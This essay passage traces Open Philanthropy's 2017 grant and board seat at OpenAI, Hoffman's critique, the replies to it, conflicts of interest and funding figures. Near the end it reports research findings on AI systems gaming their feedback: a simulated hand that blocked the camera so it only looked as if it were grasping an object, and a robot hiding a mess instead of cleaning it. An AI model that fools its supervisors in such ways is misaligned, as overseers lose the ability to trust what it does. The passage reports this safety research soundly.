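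In San Francisco, Karnofsky explained why grants to universities might not draw researchers into safety. Senior researchers already have their own interests and seldom change subject. Junior researchers are wary of a subject that no senior people work on, because they can't see a career in it. Labs like OpenAI could help because they had an outsized influence on whether researchers saw safety as "a legitimate career", as he later told Wiblin and Harris.

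The mechanism is plausible, and both men had a recent example. OpenAI and DeepMind had jointly published a method for teaching an AI system behaviours that people can recognise but can't define precisely. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip, and the system learned to do a backflip from these choices. Dewey was pleased to see the safety teams of two possible competitors working together, but he said Open Philanthropy had neither funded the collaboration nor played a direct role in it. The example therefore supports the claim that leading labs can make safety work respectable, but not the claim that they needed this grant to do it.

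Open Philanthropy wrote about the legitimacy that safety work would gain, but not about any legitimacy OpenAI might gain. Its write-up also had no section on how the grant might do harm, although Karnofsky told the San Francisco audience that internal proposals had to cover a grant's possible problems. These omissions could be innocent. Open Philanthropy warned that its full thinking on the size of the grant would be too hard to communicate, and it may never have occurred to the staff that a lab with such famous founders could gain standing from Open Philanthropy.

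Karnofsky still vouched for the lab in public. In June 2017 he said that its founders had "genuinely really good intentions" and were willing to give up profits for them. In the 2018 interview he described its leaders as passionately committed to safety. He added that they and Open Philanthropy had often disagreed about what this meant, but that he was optimistic. When Wiblin asked whether he had made a useful contribution on the board, he replied that a director shouldn't try to separate his own work from what the organisation had done.

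This was a reasonable answer, since directors have to keep confidences, but it gave listeners a favourable judgement of OpenAI and little of the evidence behind it. The interview was for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, so many listeners were presumably interested in working on AI risk. Wiblin disclosed that Good Ventures was 80,000 Hours' largest funder, and said he didn't think this had affected the interview.

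### An earlier disagreement about openness

In the write-up, Open Philanthropy recalled that it had disagreed with OpenAI's original plan to reduce risk by distributing AI widely. It thought wide distribution might turn out to be right, but that the opposite might be right if institutions needed to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent accidents or misuse. It listed Scott Alexander's critical essay among its sources. Since the launch, OpenAI had published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though it expected that there might be further disagreements.

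Dewey denied that the grant was a strong vote for openness. As he understood it, OpenAI regarded openness as a good place to start and would not feel bound to release something it expected to have horrible consequences.

Open Philanthropy counted both the values it shared with OpenAI and their different starting assumptions in favour of the partnership. There is some sense in this, although it can look like an argument that no fact could have counted against. A director is unlikely to persuade people whose aims oppose his own, and has little to offer people who already agree with him about everything. Karnofsky thought OpenAI was in a "sweet spot" between these extremes.

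The change in OpenAI's position on openness partly supports this, because it suggests that the lab's leaders could be persuaded. But they changed their position before Karnofsky joined the board. Some of OpenAI's staff already knew people at Open Philanthropy, and conversations between them may have helped. If so, informal contact had achieved something without a board seat or $30 million.

### Why $30 million

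Open Philanthropy expected readers to be surprised by the size of the OpenAI grant, which was sixty times the $500,000 it had given MIRI in 2016. It had kept that MIRI grant small because it was unconvinced by MIRI's approach to safety research and found the technical quality hard to judge. Later in 2017 it raised its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, 2017), an eighth of what OpenAI received over the same length of time.

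Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI because it wanted a close relationship with an important lab, not because it favored a particular line of safety research. It thought plans for more than ten years ahead were very unreliable, and that such a relationship would let it respond to whatever happened. It expected that if transformative AI came within twenty years, OpenAI would have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It was generally willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large benefit. Karnofsky compared this kind of philanthropy to venture capital, in which nine failures out of ten are acceptable if the one success is big enough.

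This reasoning can justify a grant that will probably fail, but it assumes that failure would waste only money. That is true for a venture capitalist, who can lose only what he has invested. But if the critics were right about reputational cover, a failed partnership could leave OpenAI with trust it had not earned, and the loss would be greater than $30 million.

Open Philanthropy's last reason was that OpenAI had other large sources of money. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing too much of an organisation's budget, and it was comfortable with its share here. The other funding also limited its influence, because OpenAI could ignore its advice and manage without its money. Hoffman, whose criticism appeared the next month, rejected the suggestion that Open Philanthropy merely had $30 million to spend and nowhere else to put it, since that would contradict its statement that the partnership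 was the point.

### The questions for renewal

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a deeper one at the end of the three years. It would ask:

- whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, or had changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking;
- whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading AI research groups;
- how far the two organisations agreed about the risks of advanced AI.

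Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing those risks, "and/or" whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it to become one. Open Philanthropy could therefore renew the grant because OpenAI was behaving well, even if Karnofsky had changed nothing, or because he was improving a lab that was not yet good.

By February 2018 Karnofsky was basing the decision to continue almost entirely on OpenAI's behaviour. He said he would be happy to continue if OpenAI was on track to do everything it could for AI safety, whether or not Open Philanthropy deserved any of the credit, and that otherwise he would not continue.

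Open Philanthropy had justified this grant by the influence it expected to gain. That justification fails if OpenAI would have behaved just as well without Karnofsky on the board, even though a funder who cares about results doesn't need to claim credit for them. None of the published questions concerned the trust OpenAI might gain from the partnership, so a reviewer could have judged the grant a success without considering the critics' main worry. The dispute over how much the board seat achieved began only later.

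### Housemates and advisers

Open Philanthropy disclosed several personal ties at the end of its write-up. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, the two OpenAI researchers who advised it on technical matters, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The advisers' role matters at least as much as the living arrangements. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind were the labs to be close to, and at least two of these advisers worked at one of the two labs. Karnofsky also told the San Francisco audience that he would measure the progress of safety research partly by asking the advisers how good it was. His example of good safety research was the back-flip paper, and he said the advisers were its main authors.

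Few people in 2017 understood both machine learning and the arguments about AI catastrophe, so Open Philanthropy did not have many experts to choose from. A year later Karnofsky was still hoping to hire someone whose whole job would be to compare approaches to safety research. His reliance on Amodei and Christiano was therefore understandable, but their judgement of OpenAI was still not independent.

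OpenAI later employed Daniela Amodei too, and both she and her brother became vice-presidents. Some critics compared this to companies trying to capture a regulator by hiring its officials' relatives. An official whose family depends on a company may go easy on it without any explicit bargain. Open Philanthropy could withhold money and approval, but it was not a regulator and could not forbid OpenAI to do anything. Any capture would therefore mainly have affected its willingness to criticise OpenAI in public.

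Others replied that each organization was trying to capture the other. Open Philanthropy wanted a board seat and wanted people who cared about safety to rise within the lab, so the promotion of two such people could mean its plan was working. The grant's origin supports this reply, since OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research and Open Philanthropy proposed the partnership. Dario Amodei already worked at OpenAI before the grant, so the lab can't have hired him as a reward for it.

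The promotions alone don't show which side influenced the other more, because we would expect them under either explanation. Both could also be true, since Karnofsky's friends might have made OpenAI more careful while his closeness to them made him a less reliable judge of it. Karnofsky said that he and Cari Tuna, Open Philanthropy's president, gave final approval to its grants, and the disclosure does not mention whether he stepped aside for this one. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing these ties, but the disclosure helped only those who read the write-up, and many people would have heard of the grant and the board seat without seeing it.

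## April 2017: Ben Hoffman's criticism of the grant and the replies

In April 2017, Ben Hoffman criticized the grant in three posts on his blog, which he copied to LessWrong. He took much of his evidence from Open Philanthropy's write-up. He knew some of the people involved and had once shared a house with Christiano. Several of the readers who replied had friends or colleagues at OpenAI or Open Philanthropy, and some of the best replies are in the comments.

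### The price argument

Some people thought the board seat was a bargain. OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, and for $30 million, or 3 per cent of that, Open Philanthropy got a say in running the lab. In his post on the board seat, Hoffman used the same figure to argue that the seat was very expensive. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. OpenAI gave Open Philanthropy something valuable, a place on its board.
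2. Three per cent of its expected funds was too little money to matter to OpenAI.
3. OpenAI must therefore have received something other than money.
4. The obvious candidate is public support. By donating, Open Philanthropy took the position of "a material supporter of the project".

On this view, the less money OpenAI took, the more the support must have been worth to it, and the donation was "simply a customary part of the ritual".

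The weak point is step 4, because a lab can want other things from a funder, such as advice. Hoffman argued in the comments that if OpenAI had only wanted Karnofsky's opinion, it could have asked him to come over and talk. Hoffman would not have presumed that such a conversation had large hidden downsides. He saw becoming a donor with a board seat as more like a transaction, in which the donor offers its backing and gets to do "some of the steering" in return. He thought even a nominal donation suggested that OpenAI valued visible support as well as advice.

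This explains why Open Philanthropy wanted a vote, since a director can insist on things that an adviser can only suggest. It is less convincing about OpenAI's motives. A blogger called Aceso Under Glass, a friend of Dario Amodei, made up another story to show that the known facts fitted more than one explanation. In her story, OpenAI valued Karnofsky's judgement and would happily have given him a seat for nothing, but took a donation so that it had an excuse to refuse other organisations that asked for seats: "Pretending to charge admission makes it easier to tell them no." Hoffman replied that most of this was probably true and that it filled in a part of his own account. But it is a rival account. If OpenAI would have given the seat away to get Karnofsky's help, the low price is evidence that it wanted his help, not evidence of how much Open Philanthropy's good name was worth.

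She also made the objection, described earlier, that OpenAI already had money, famous founders and all the talent it wanted. This only partly answers the price argument. She accepted that OpenAI didn't need the money, but if it didn't need the endorsement either, the seat is harder to explain unless OpenAI really did want the advice.

Another reader, Kelsey, objected to step 2. Pledged money isn't necessarily available, so $30 million might be a large share of what OpenAI could actually spend. The grant might also be a trial, which would give OpenAI the hope of $10 million a year or more for much longer than three years. Hoffman found her objection plausible but didn't think it justified the grant. If the donation didn't materially enlarge OpenAI, he argued, then OpenAI was getting something other than money from it. If it did, Open Philanthropy was paying to scale up "an organization with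 a mission of increasing AI risk". Aceso Under Glass pointed out that this second possibility has nothing to do with the price, since supporting an organisation that makes catastrophe more likely is a mistake on any terms. She was right, and this half of Hoffman's argument mostly repeats the complaint about racing, so it is only as strong as that complaint.

Hoffman considered only the reasons that Open Philanthropy had published. People had confidently told him about various secret plans, but these often contradicted each other, and he noticed that most of the friendly explanations required somebody to have misled the public about the deal. Judging a funder by its published reasons is a fair way to hold it to account, but Open Philanthropy's write-up is poor evidence of why OpenAI accepted the grant.

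### How OpenAI offered the seat

The "no worries if not" remark comes from the EA Forum thread about the board seat, where someone on the funder's side later described the offer. The comments now appear without a name, but Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for Good Ventures' grants, almost certainly wrote them. In one, the writer mentions watching many rounds of funding "as a board member at Vicarious", and that comment also appears word for word on Moskovitz's own forum profile. Vicarious listed him among its directors and advisers. The writer also calls the funders "we" and says that he had reread messages from 2016 and discussed them with Karnofsky.

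Moskovitz did not think OpenAI had given up much by granting the seat. He wrote that young companies normally give board seats to major investors and want to be on good terms with them. As he remembered it, Altman was inviting Open Philanthropy to join in, rather than selling a seat to avoid a worse deal elsewhere.

This account weakens the idea of a sale, and with it the price argument, because someone who gives a thing away casually isn't asking a high price for it, in money or anything else. It fits Hoffman's conclusion a little better than his argument. Altman apparently liked the idea of having Open Philanthropy involved for its own sake, and its reputation among people worried about AI may have been part of the attraction. But he seems to have been ready to do without it, so he probably didn't regard the endorsement as essential. Moskovitz had an interest in defending the grant, which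 his own money had paid for, and he was describing Altman's attitude from old messages.

He also saw practically no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. He thought it more likely that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and brought forward its 2019 fundraising, when it created a for-profit company, or that its other donors would have given more. One commenter was less sure. He compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn at a million dollars a draw, with perhaps a 1 per cent chance each time of an impressive result that would attract the next investor, so more money would buy more chances. Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy. He said that raising money at Vicarious had required somebody to get excited about the story, along with some smaller technical milestones.

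If he is right about that, reputation matters more to a lab's growth than the commenter's urn analogy implies, because a young lab's supporters are part of its story. He didn't draw this conclusion, and investors looking for profit may not have cared what Open Philanthropy thought.

### What OpenAI actually received

Kelsey's doubt about the pledges turned out to be correct. OpenAI (2024) stated, in response to a lawsuit from Musk, that its non-profit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, and that Musk himself had said they should announce $1 billion. OpenAI had a motive to make Musk's share look small, but its tax filings show nearly the same total. TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Funding Controversy* gives total donations through 2021 as $133.2 million. YC Research, one of the backers OpenAI named at its launch, gave nothing.

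Thirty million dollars is about 22 per cent of that total, not 3 per cent. This assumes that Open Philanthropy paid the whole grant on schedule, which is consistent with the dates. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2020, the annual return that American charities file, shows gross receipts of less than $3.5 million. No $10 million instalment can have arrived that year, so the three payments would have fallen between 2017 and 2019, when OpenAI still relied on donations. The grant was at least two-thirds of everything Musk gave and about eight times Altman's gift, a loan of about $3.8 million that he forgave.

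The grant probably also became more important after the two sides agreed on it. According to *After I received these reassurances* (2026), which covers Musk's side of the court case, he was giving OpenAI $5 million a quarter and paying the rent on its main office. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was half of what Musk gave in cash until he stopped. *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* reports Altman's recollection that OpenAI was "running the org on a shoestring" with very little cash in reserve. OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got slightly less than $50 million, so a $10 million instalment would have been about a fifth of that year's funding.

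These figures seriously weaken the price argument. Its second step was that the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, but it clearly did over the life of the grant. Hoffman could reply that the argument depends on what OpenAI believed when it made the deal. In 2016 Musk was still paying and the $1 billion pledge may have looked real, so the founders might have thought of $30 million as a small sum. They may also have expected to need far more than anyone was giving. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) quotes Musk telling them, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." But OpenAI had announced at its launch that it would spend only a tiny fraction of the billion in the next few years, and Hoffman quoted that sentence in his third post. Even in April 2017, it made more sense to compare the grant with a few years' spending than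 with the full pledge.

OpenAI may still have gained legitimacy from the grant, since a funder can supply a fifth of a lab's money and also improve its reputation. But Hoffman can no longer infer the endorsement from the size of the grant, so he needs other evidence for it.

The other half of Hoffman's dilemma, that the money materially enlarged the lab, is much stronger than it looked in 2017. Moskovitz guessed that other donors would have filled the gap, which is doubtful for 2018, when OpenAI raised only half its target. His other guess, that the for-profit company would have come sooner without the grant, is more plausible, and it led him to hope that the grant had slowed OpenAI down a little. The larger share also helps the defence, because a director whose employer supplies a fifth of the budget is harder to ignore than one whose employer supplies 3 per cent. Karnofsky may therefore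 have had more bargaining power than either side realised.

### Attention, talent and the name of AI safety

Hoffman had made a broader case at the beginning of the month in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. Part of it was about racing, but he also listed harms OpenAI could do even if its research never came near superintelligence.

Hoffman expected the grant to draw attention away from other AI safety work. He wrote that Open Philanthropy did not think OpenAI was short of money, but thought Karnofsky could be a good influence there. A fair amount of the time Karnofsky set aside for AI safety would therefore go to OpenAI, and he and Tuna decided where the field's largest funder gave its money. Hoffman also suspected that organisations working on the long-run problem would eventually find it harder to raise funds. The grant was already larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI,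 FHI, the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley put together. He suspected that such organisations would find it harder to recruit too, because newcomers to AI safety would see OpenAI first.

Christiano, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, replied in the comments under *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, speaking only for himself. On whether OpenAI was a distraction, he defended his own line of research but agreed "that today OpenAI is not investing much in alignment". Days earlier, Open Philanthropy had announced its largest grant ever as part of its work on AI risk. Christiano's admission is the best evidence in any of the threads that a newcomer who took OpenAI for a safety organisation would have been wrong at the time. He didn't think the low investment counted against the lab's future, and suggested that people worried about alignment should push for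 more investment in it instead of attacking openness.

Christiano also disputed the claim that adding another lab must make cooperation harder. He wrote that many groups are generally harder to coordinate than a few, but that an additional group with good enough intentions could help the others cooperate. He asked whether Hoffman, in Musk's position and believing that Google and DeepMind were likely to do something destructive, would really have left AI development to them and hoped for the best. For Christiano, the disagreement was about whether OpenAI would be more committed than the others to making AI go well. That depends on character and incentives, which outsiders could hardly judge except by relying on people like him.

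Hoffman answered that if OpenAI was only one lab among many, its main effect was "eating up unjustified buzz". This would draw attention away from both AI research and AI safety. He thought safety would lose more, because most AI labs did not present themselves as safety organisations.

Sarah Constantin, another critic in the thread, worried about what "AI safety" would come to mean. MIRI had set out to make even a superintelligence that rewrites its own program provably safe. Christiano was trying to control what he called "prosaic AI", systems that developers might build with known machine learning methods. One of his approaches was to have people give feedback during training. Constantin did not object to starting with this easier problem. But OpenAI was the largest and most visible institution working on AI safety, and she expected the grant to convince technical people that AI safety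 consisted only of the easier problem.

Constantin thought they would be glad to believe this. If it were true, someone could take a doctorate in machine learning, work on safety for a while and return to an ordinary research job without harming their career. If the real solution required entirely new fields of mathematics, as she suspected, safety work would demand a much greater sacrifice. Karnofsky hoped that the leading labs would make safety a respectable career in machine learning, but Constantin feared that such a career might be in the wrong subject.

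Christiano denied that MIRI considered his problem too easy. As he understood it, MIRI thought his approach could not work, while he himself gave it about an even chance. He wanted researchers to try the easy approaches thoroughly "before trying to rally the community behind a crazy hard approach". Hoffman thought it more than 50 per cent likely that MIRI was right and that AGI needs a different kind of safety work. In that case, he wrote, "people will work on the easier problem and call it the harder one".

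Part of the argument about legitimacy therefore depended on an unsettled technical question, whether Christiano's methods could be extended to very capable systems. If they could, OpenAI's small safety team was doing alignment research and had earned some of its reputation; otherwise, the team made the lab look safer than it was. Anyone judging whether OpenAI deserved its good reputation first had to form a view on this question, which few of the newcomers Hoffman was worried about could have done.

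Several readers thought that OpenAI's prestige would do more good than harm. Jeffrey Ladish argued that AI safety would gain credibility if people close to it made real progress on problems in machine learning, which MIRI and FHI could not do. Whoever built AGI would then be more likely to have taken safety research seriously. Replying to a similar argument elsewhere in the thread, Hoffman granted that more people would treat the words "AI safety" as prestigious, but he wanted some of those people to actually do the research. He also thought the prestige had a downside, because OpenAI was diluting the idea of safety by implying that giving everybody access to AI was a safety measure.

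A commenter under the board-seat post agreed with Hoffman about the grant's social effect but doubted that it was bad. The commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy might have thought MIRI's manner was driving capable researchers away from AI safety, and wanted to show them a more respectable side of the field. There was little evidence for this guess. Aceso Under Glass replied that people who had worried about AI early had "paid a high social price" for it, and now saw the money going to more presentable latecomers. She sympathised, but thought their hurt had almost nothing to do with which policy would best prevent dangerous AI. Hoffman agreed that their hurt and the choice of policy were logically separate, but he expected people who had worried about AI before it was fashionable to have better judgement.

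Readers also disagreed about what OpenAI was promising. One wrote that everybody close to the lab agreed it was now open in name only, and that it kept the word because the public liked it. Another had heard Musk say at that year's Asilomar meeting that making AI democratic was his top concern. A third pointed out that Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of the lab's senior people, had said they would not release anything dangerous. This looked to Hoffman like "strategic ambiguity". He suggested that outsiders ignore the specific promises and treat OpenAI as a bid for the "Good Guys AI" brand. He also thought something had gone wrong when a lab publicly promised to do what experts considered harmful and so few of them complained.

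Christiano found this sort of criticism unhelpful. He wrote that if everyone agreed there was a good kind of openness, people should help OpenAI adopt it instead of making its staff feel bad about past careless wording. His advice makes sense for someone with friends at the lab who will listen, but it is little help to outsiders, who can judge the lab only by its public promises.

### Endorsements that rest on each other

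Later that month, Hoffman's *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* turned to the funder's reputation. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy were among its most trusted institutions, and Hoffman had once worked for GiveWell.

The value of an endorsement depends on the endorser's record, and Hoffman thought the record behind this one was thinner than it looked. GiveWell had earned its reputation by carefully predicting how much good various charities would do, but as far as he knew, nobody had checked whether the predictions came true. GiveWell measured its own success by website visits and donations made on its advice, which reflected how much people trusted it. One of its early favourites was VillageReach, which helped deliver vaccines in Mozambique and which GiveWell estimated could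 save a life for $1,000. GiveWell later doubted this estimate, but according to Hoffman it kept counting donations to VillageReach as part of its impact.

He then traced that trust through two further stages. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell and inherited its good name, but funded projects whose results were much harder to check. Then it paid for a seat on OpenAI's board. Hoffman argued that buying control of an organisation implies a claim to better judgement than the people who already run it, and he could find no results to support that claim. He called the pattern a "moral confidence game", in which an organisation treats the trust it already has as a track record that justifies more trust. He compared this to a three-year-old he had heard about, who covered her own behaviour chart with stickers.

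The Centre for Effective Altruism had meanwhile begun advising people to give through four new funds, all run by staff of GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. A donor who trusted the Centre was therefore trusting Open Philanthropy. Such a donor might think that several independent organisations had approved of OpenAI, when there had been only one judgement, which OpenAI researchers had helped form as advisers.

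Readers objected that the donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, didn't have to rely on reputation. One compared them to people who first visit a restaurant because of its reviews and come back because they liked the food. Hoffman replied that a diner knows whether the meal was good, while a donor seldom finds out whether a donation did good, because its effects fall on other people. The reader answered that Moskovitz and Tuna could question the staff about their reasoning and could judge most grants after about two years, before they had spent much of their fortune. This is a good defence of their own trust in Open Philanthropy, but it doesn't apply to people who have never met the staff and only see a list of grants, for whom the OpenAI grant worked as an endorsement.

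Hoffman judged the grant itself less harshly than the talk of confidence games suggests. He agreed with Open Philanthropy that openness would be dangerous with very powerful AI. He also acknowledged that Karnofsky had engaged with the arguments about AI risk for longer than OpenAI's founders, and that insiders might know things he did not. He saw "good narrow reasons" to expect a small improvement at OpenAI, but weighed them against the demands on Karnofsky's attention and the possible harm of "increasing OpenAI's perceived legitimacy as a long-run AI safety organization".

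### Reading an endorsement

In a comment under *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Constantin noted a change in how Open Philanthropy chose whom to fund. GiveWell looked for the charities that did the most good per dollar, but Open Philanthropy had not compared OpenAI with everyone else working on AI safety, and seemed to have chosen it as the best candidate for a partnership. She wrote that such a choice is hard to justify in public because all the good influence happens in private. Aceso Under Glass replied that these grants were never meant as prizes in a fair competition. She said Open Philanthropy was trying to change as much as it could, and other leading labs were companies or parts of governments that could not take donations. But she admitted it would be a problem if people mistook the grants for prizes, "especially if OPP doesn't fight this perception".

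An invented example shows how much this mistake can matter. Someone who knows only that an AI lab exists puts the chance that it is careful at 50 per cent. Then he learns that a respected funder supports it.

If the funder supports influential labs in order to influence them, whether or not they are careful, an observer can't infer from a grant that a lab is careful. For example, if 50 of 100 such labs are careful and the funder supports the same share of careful and careless labs, the observer should still put the probability that a funded lab is careful at 50 per cent.

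But he may wrongly think that the funder picks labs for being careful, and supports 80 per cent of the careful ones and 10 per cent of the careless ones. He would then expect 40 careful labs and 5 careless ones to have grants, and conclude that this lab is careful with a probability of 40/45, or 89 per cent. The lab has gained 39 percentage points of trust solely because he misunderstood how the funder chooses.

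Silence from other safety organisations can make the error worse. Suppose three of them voice no criticism of the lab, and the observer thinks each is twice as likely to keep quiet about a careful lab as about a careless one. He doubles his odds of 8 to 1 three times, to 64 to 1, and is now more than 98 per cent sure that the lab is careful. But if all three depend on the same funder and would have kept quiet either way, their silence should not have changed his odds. Hoffman worried that newcomers would make this kind of mistake and take a grant and some silence for a consensus.

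The real case was less extreme, because Open Philanthropy did assess the people who ran OpenAI, and it judged them favourably. If a funder supported 60 per cent of careful labs and 40 per cent of careless ones, its grant should raise the observer's confidence that a lab was careful to 60 per cent, so his estimate of 89 per cent would be only 29 points too high. A funder that sought labs in need of reform would support careless ones more often, so its grants should lower his confidence. Open Philanthropy had explained that the case for this grant depended on the partnership, so a careful reader of its write-up had no excuse for the 89 per cent. People who saw only the name on a list could make the mistake most easily.

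A reader whom Hoffman addressed as Alyssa could think of nobody who had concluded from the grant that OpenAI must be safe. She added that Karnofsky, Sutskever and Amodei would hardly base a major grant on the opinions of people who did not exist. The reactions on record from that month mostly support her. On the LessWrong copy of *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a commenter who had followed the discussion on Hacker News and Reddit reported that people were asking whether the grant was a ploy by "the AI risk people" to gain control of OpenAI's research. A reader of Hoffman's board-seat post was fairly sure that several others on Hacker News had called the grant a slap in the face for MIRI, and neither group had concluded that OpenAI must be safe.

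People in the same thread did draw conclusions about a lab's attitude to safety from where a researcher chose to work. Ian Goodfellow, who studied how attackers can fool machine-learning systems, had recently left OpenAI for Google. One commenter took this as a sign that Google cared more about such work. Another had asked Goodfellow in person, and reported that he had moved because the colleagues he worked with every day were all at Google.

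## 2016 to 2019: the claim that safety talk recruited idealistic staff

People who take a researcher's move to a lab as a sign of confidence in it may follow him there. For example, an engineer who believed that advanced AI could kill everyone might have turned down a large salary to make a technology company's systems more capable, because she didn't want to add to the danger. She might then have accepted much the same work for less money at OpenAI, which described itself as a non-profit that wanted AI to benefit everybody and employed safety researchers whose papers she admired. She could have reasoned that they wouldn't work there if the place were reckless, and that somebody would build AGI anyway, so it had better be people like them.

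In this story, the safety researchers' reputation has produced capabilities research that money could not have bought. That is true only if her objection would have kept her out of the field and she set it aside because of the lab's reputation. Hiring an engineer who would otherwise have gone to Google helps OpenAI compete, but adds little to the total amount of capabilities research.

OpenAI's stated principles gave such an engineer a justification. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence, includes the draft of the OpenAI Charter that Altman sent to Musk in April 2018. In the draft, OpenAI promised that if a careful, well-intentioned project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. OpenAI also wrote that it would stay at the cutting edge of capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy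 alone would be insufficient". Anyone who accepted this could think of ordinary capabilities research as a contribution to safety.

In 2017, Hoffman feared that OpenAI would draw talent away from groups like MIRI. He did not argue that talk of safety was overcoming people's scruples about building AI, a stronger charge that critics mostly made after 2020.

One commenter under *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* wondered whether researchers like Christiano could make OpenAI more careful if enough of them worked there. Someone replied that this could work only if it became common knowledge that "no one credible" thought OpenAI's original mandate was good for long-run safety. On this view, worried people could join the lab as long as they publicly withheld their approval. Few employees could keep doing so, and applicants would still see these researchers' names on the staff list.

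### Do moral messages attract workers?

Economists have tested a simpler version of the mechanism. Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a real company for *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019) and hired people for short-term work. They offered different wages to more than 1,100 job seekers and told some of them about the company's charitable work. The charitable message raised the number of applicants by 25 per cent, about as much as a 36 per cent wage increase. It also attracted people who worked faster and made fewer mistakes.

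Vanessa Burbano had found something similar in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016). She hired people for small jobs through two online marketplaces and told a random selection of them about the employer's good works. Those she told were willing to work for less, and the strongest performers gave up the most pay.

These experiments are good evidence that a moral message can change who applies and what they will accept, because the message was shown to people at random. They are also consistent with the worry that a lab might attract the people it most wants with such a message. But the jobs in the experiments were short and fairly dull, whereas AI researchers choose among careers that pay hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Researchers also care about their colleagues, their computing resources and how interesting the problem is, any of which could matter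 more to them than a mission statement.

The job seekers also had no moral objection to the work, so the charitable message only made an acceptable job more attractive. The engineer in the story thinks the work may be terribly harmful, and she needs a reason to believe it isn't. A message that attracts people to harmless work might fail to persuade her, or it might matter to her far more than any wage. We can't tell which from either experiment.

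### Advice to take the jobs

80,000 Hours was helping people get hired at OpenAI while Hoffman was warning them about it. In July 2017 Robert Wiblin interviewed Dario Amodei for its podcast, and they discussed OpenAI's plans and how listeners could start careers in machine learning. In November 2018 Catherine Olsson of Google Brain and Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI appeared on the podcast. Ziegler had left a doctorate in machine learning at Stanford that might have taken six years. He spent about six weeks preparing for OpenAI's interview and got a job as an engineer on safety research.

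Ziegler's story shows why the advice appealed to people. 80,000 Hours thought work on AI risk needed skilled people more than money, and a good software engineer could apparently start contributing within months. The leading labs had the experienced researchers and the computers that a beginner needed. For someone like Ziegler, the realistic alternative was several more years of study, and he might have ended up in an ordinary machine-learning job anyway.

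This advice was to work on safety at a lab, and following it did not require doing capabilities research. A critic could still object that each new safety researcher makes the lab look better to the next applicant, who may join a different team. If so, safety researchers cause some harm just by being on the staff, and good safety research adds to it by further improving the lab's reputation.

Karnofsky's hopes for the field depended on much the same process. In June 2017, when discussing how to fund the field, he had argued that junior researchers avoid a subject that has no senior people, so a few respected safety researchers in a lab should attract younger ones. He wanted this because it would produce more alignment research. Critics worry that the same respected researchers also attract people who end up making AI more powerful. It is hard to accept one of these effects and dismiss the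 other, so the disagreement is mostly about how large each was.

### What the safety researchers produced

The best reply to the charge is that the safety researchers were doing real work. Hoffman accepted this in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI seemed "genuinely concerned about AI safety", and cited as an example *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper by Christiano, Amodei and four others.

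That paper took a subject that many scientists associated with science fiction and turned it into problems that machine-learning researchers could study. Its main example is a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it if its reward depends on seeing no mess. While learning, it might try something dangerous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. The paper also covers how people could supervise a robot when they have time to check only a little of its work, and how the robot would cope in a building unlike the one it trained in.

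OpenAI gained some of its standing in safety by hiring people who already had it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors, and only John Schulman worked at OpenAI when it came out. Amodei was then at Google. He and Christiano joined OpenAI afterwards, so by 2017 half the authors worked there. A student who admired the paper and wanted to work with the people who wrote it would naturally have looked to OpenAI.

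The backflip experiment is more plausibly the labs' own work. In GiveWell's transcript, Karnofsky explains why he thought this kind of research was important. Programmers usually train a system by rewarding it for something they can measure. A goal like maximising the money in a bank account is easy to define, but one like making the world "a nice place" is very hard. He feared a future with powerful systems that could pursue the first kind of goal but not the second.

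Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried to get round this by having the system learn the goal from people's choices. It works like this:

1. The simulated robot moves at random, and a person sees two short clips and picks the better one.
2. A second program, the reward model, gives each clip a score. If the scores are *a* and *b*, the model predicts that the person will choose the first clip with probability e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). With scores of 2 and 1, for example, that is 73 per cent.
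3. The researchers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the person's actual choices.
4. The robot practises whatever earns a high score, and the person then compares clips of its new behaviour.

The robot learned to do a backflip without a written definition of the move, using about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time.

The researchers also reported a failure. A simulated hand that they were training to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was holding it. This was a small example of a problem the AI-risk community feared, in which a system learns to satisfy its supervisors without doing what they want. A lab interested only in its image would have had little reason to publish it. Shane Legg, a founder of one of the two AGI labs, co-wrote the paper with staff of the other.

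### How the method came to sell chatbots

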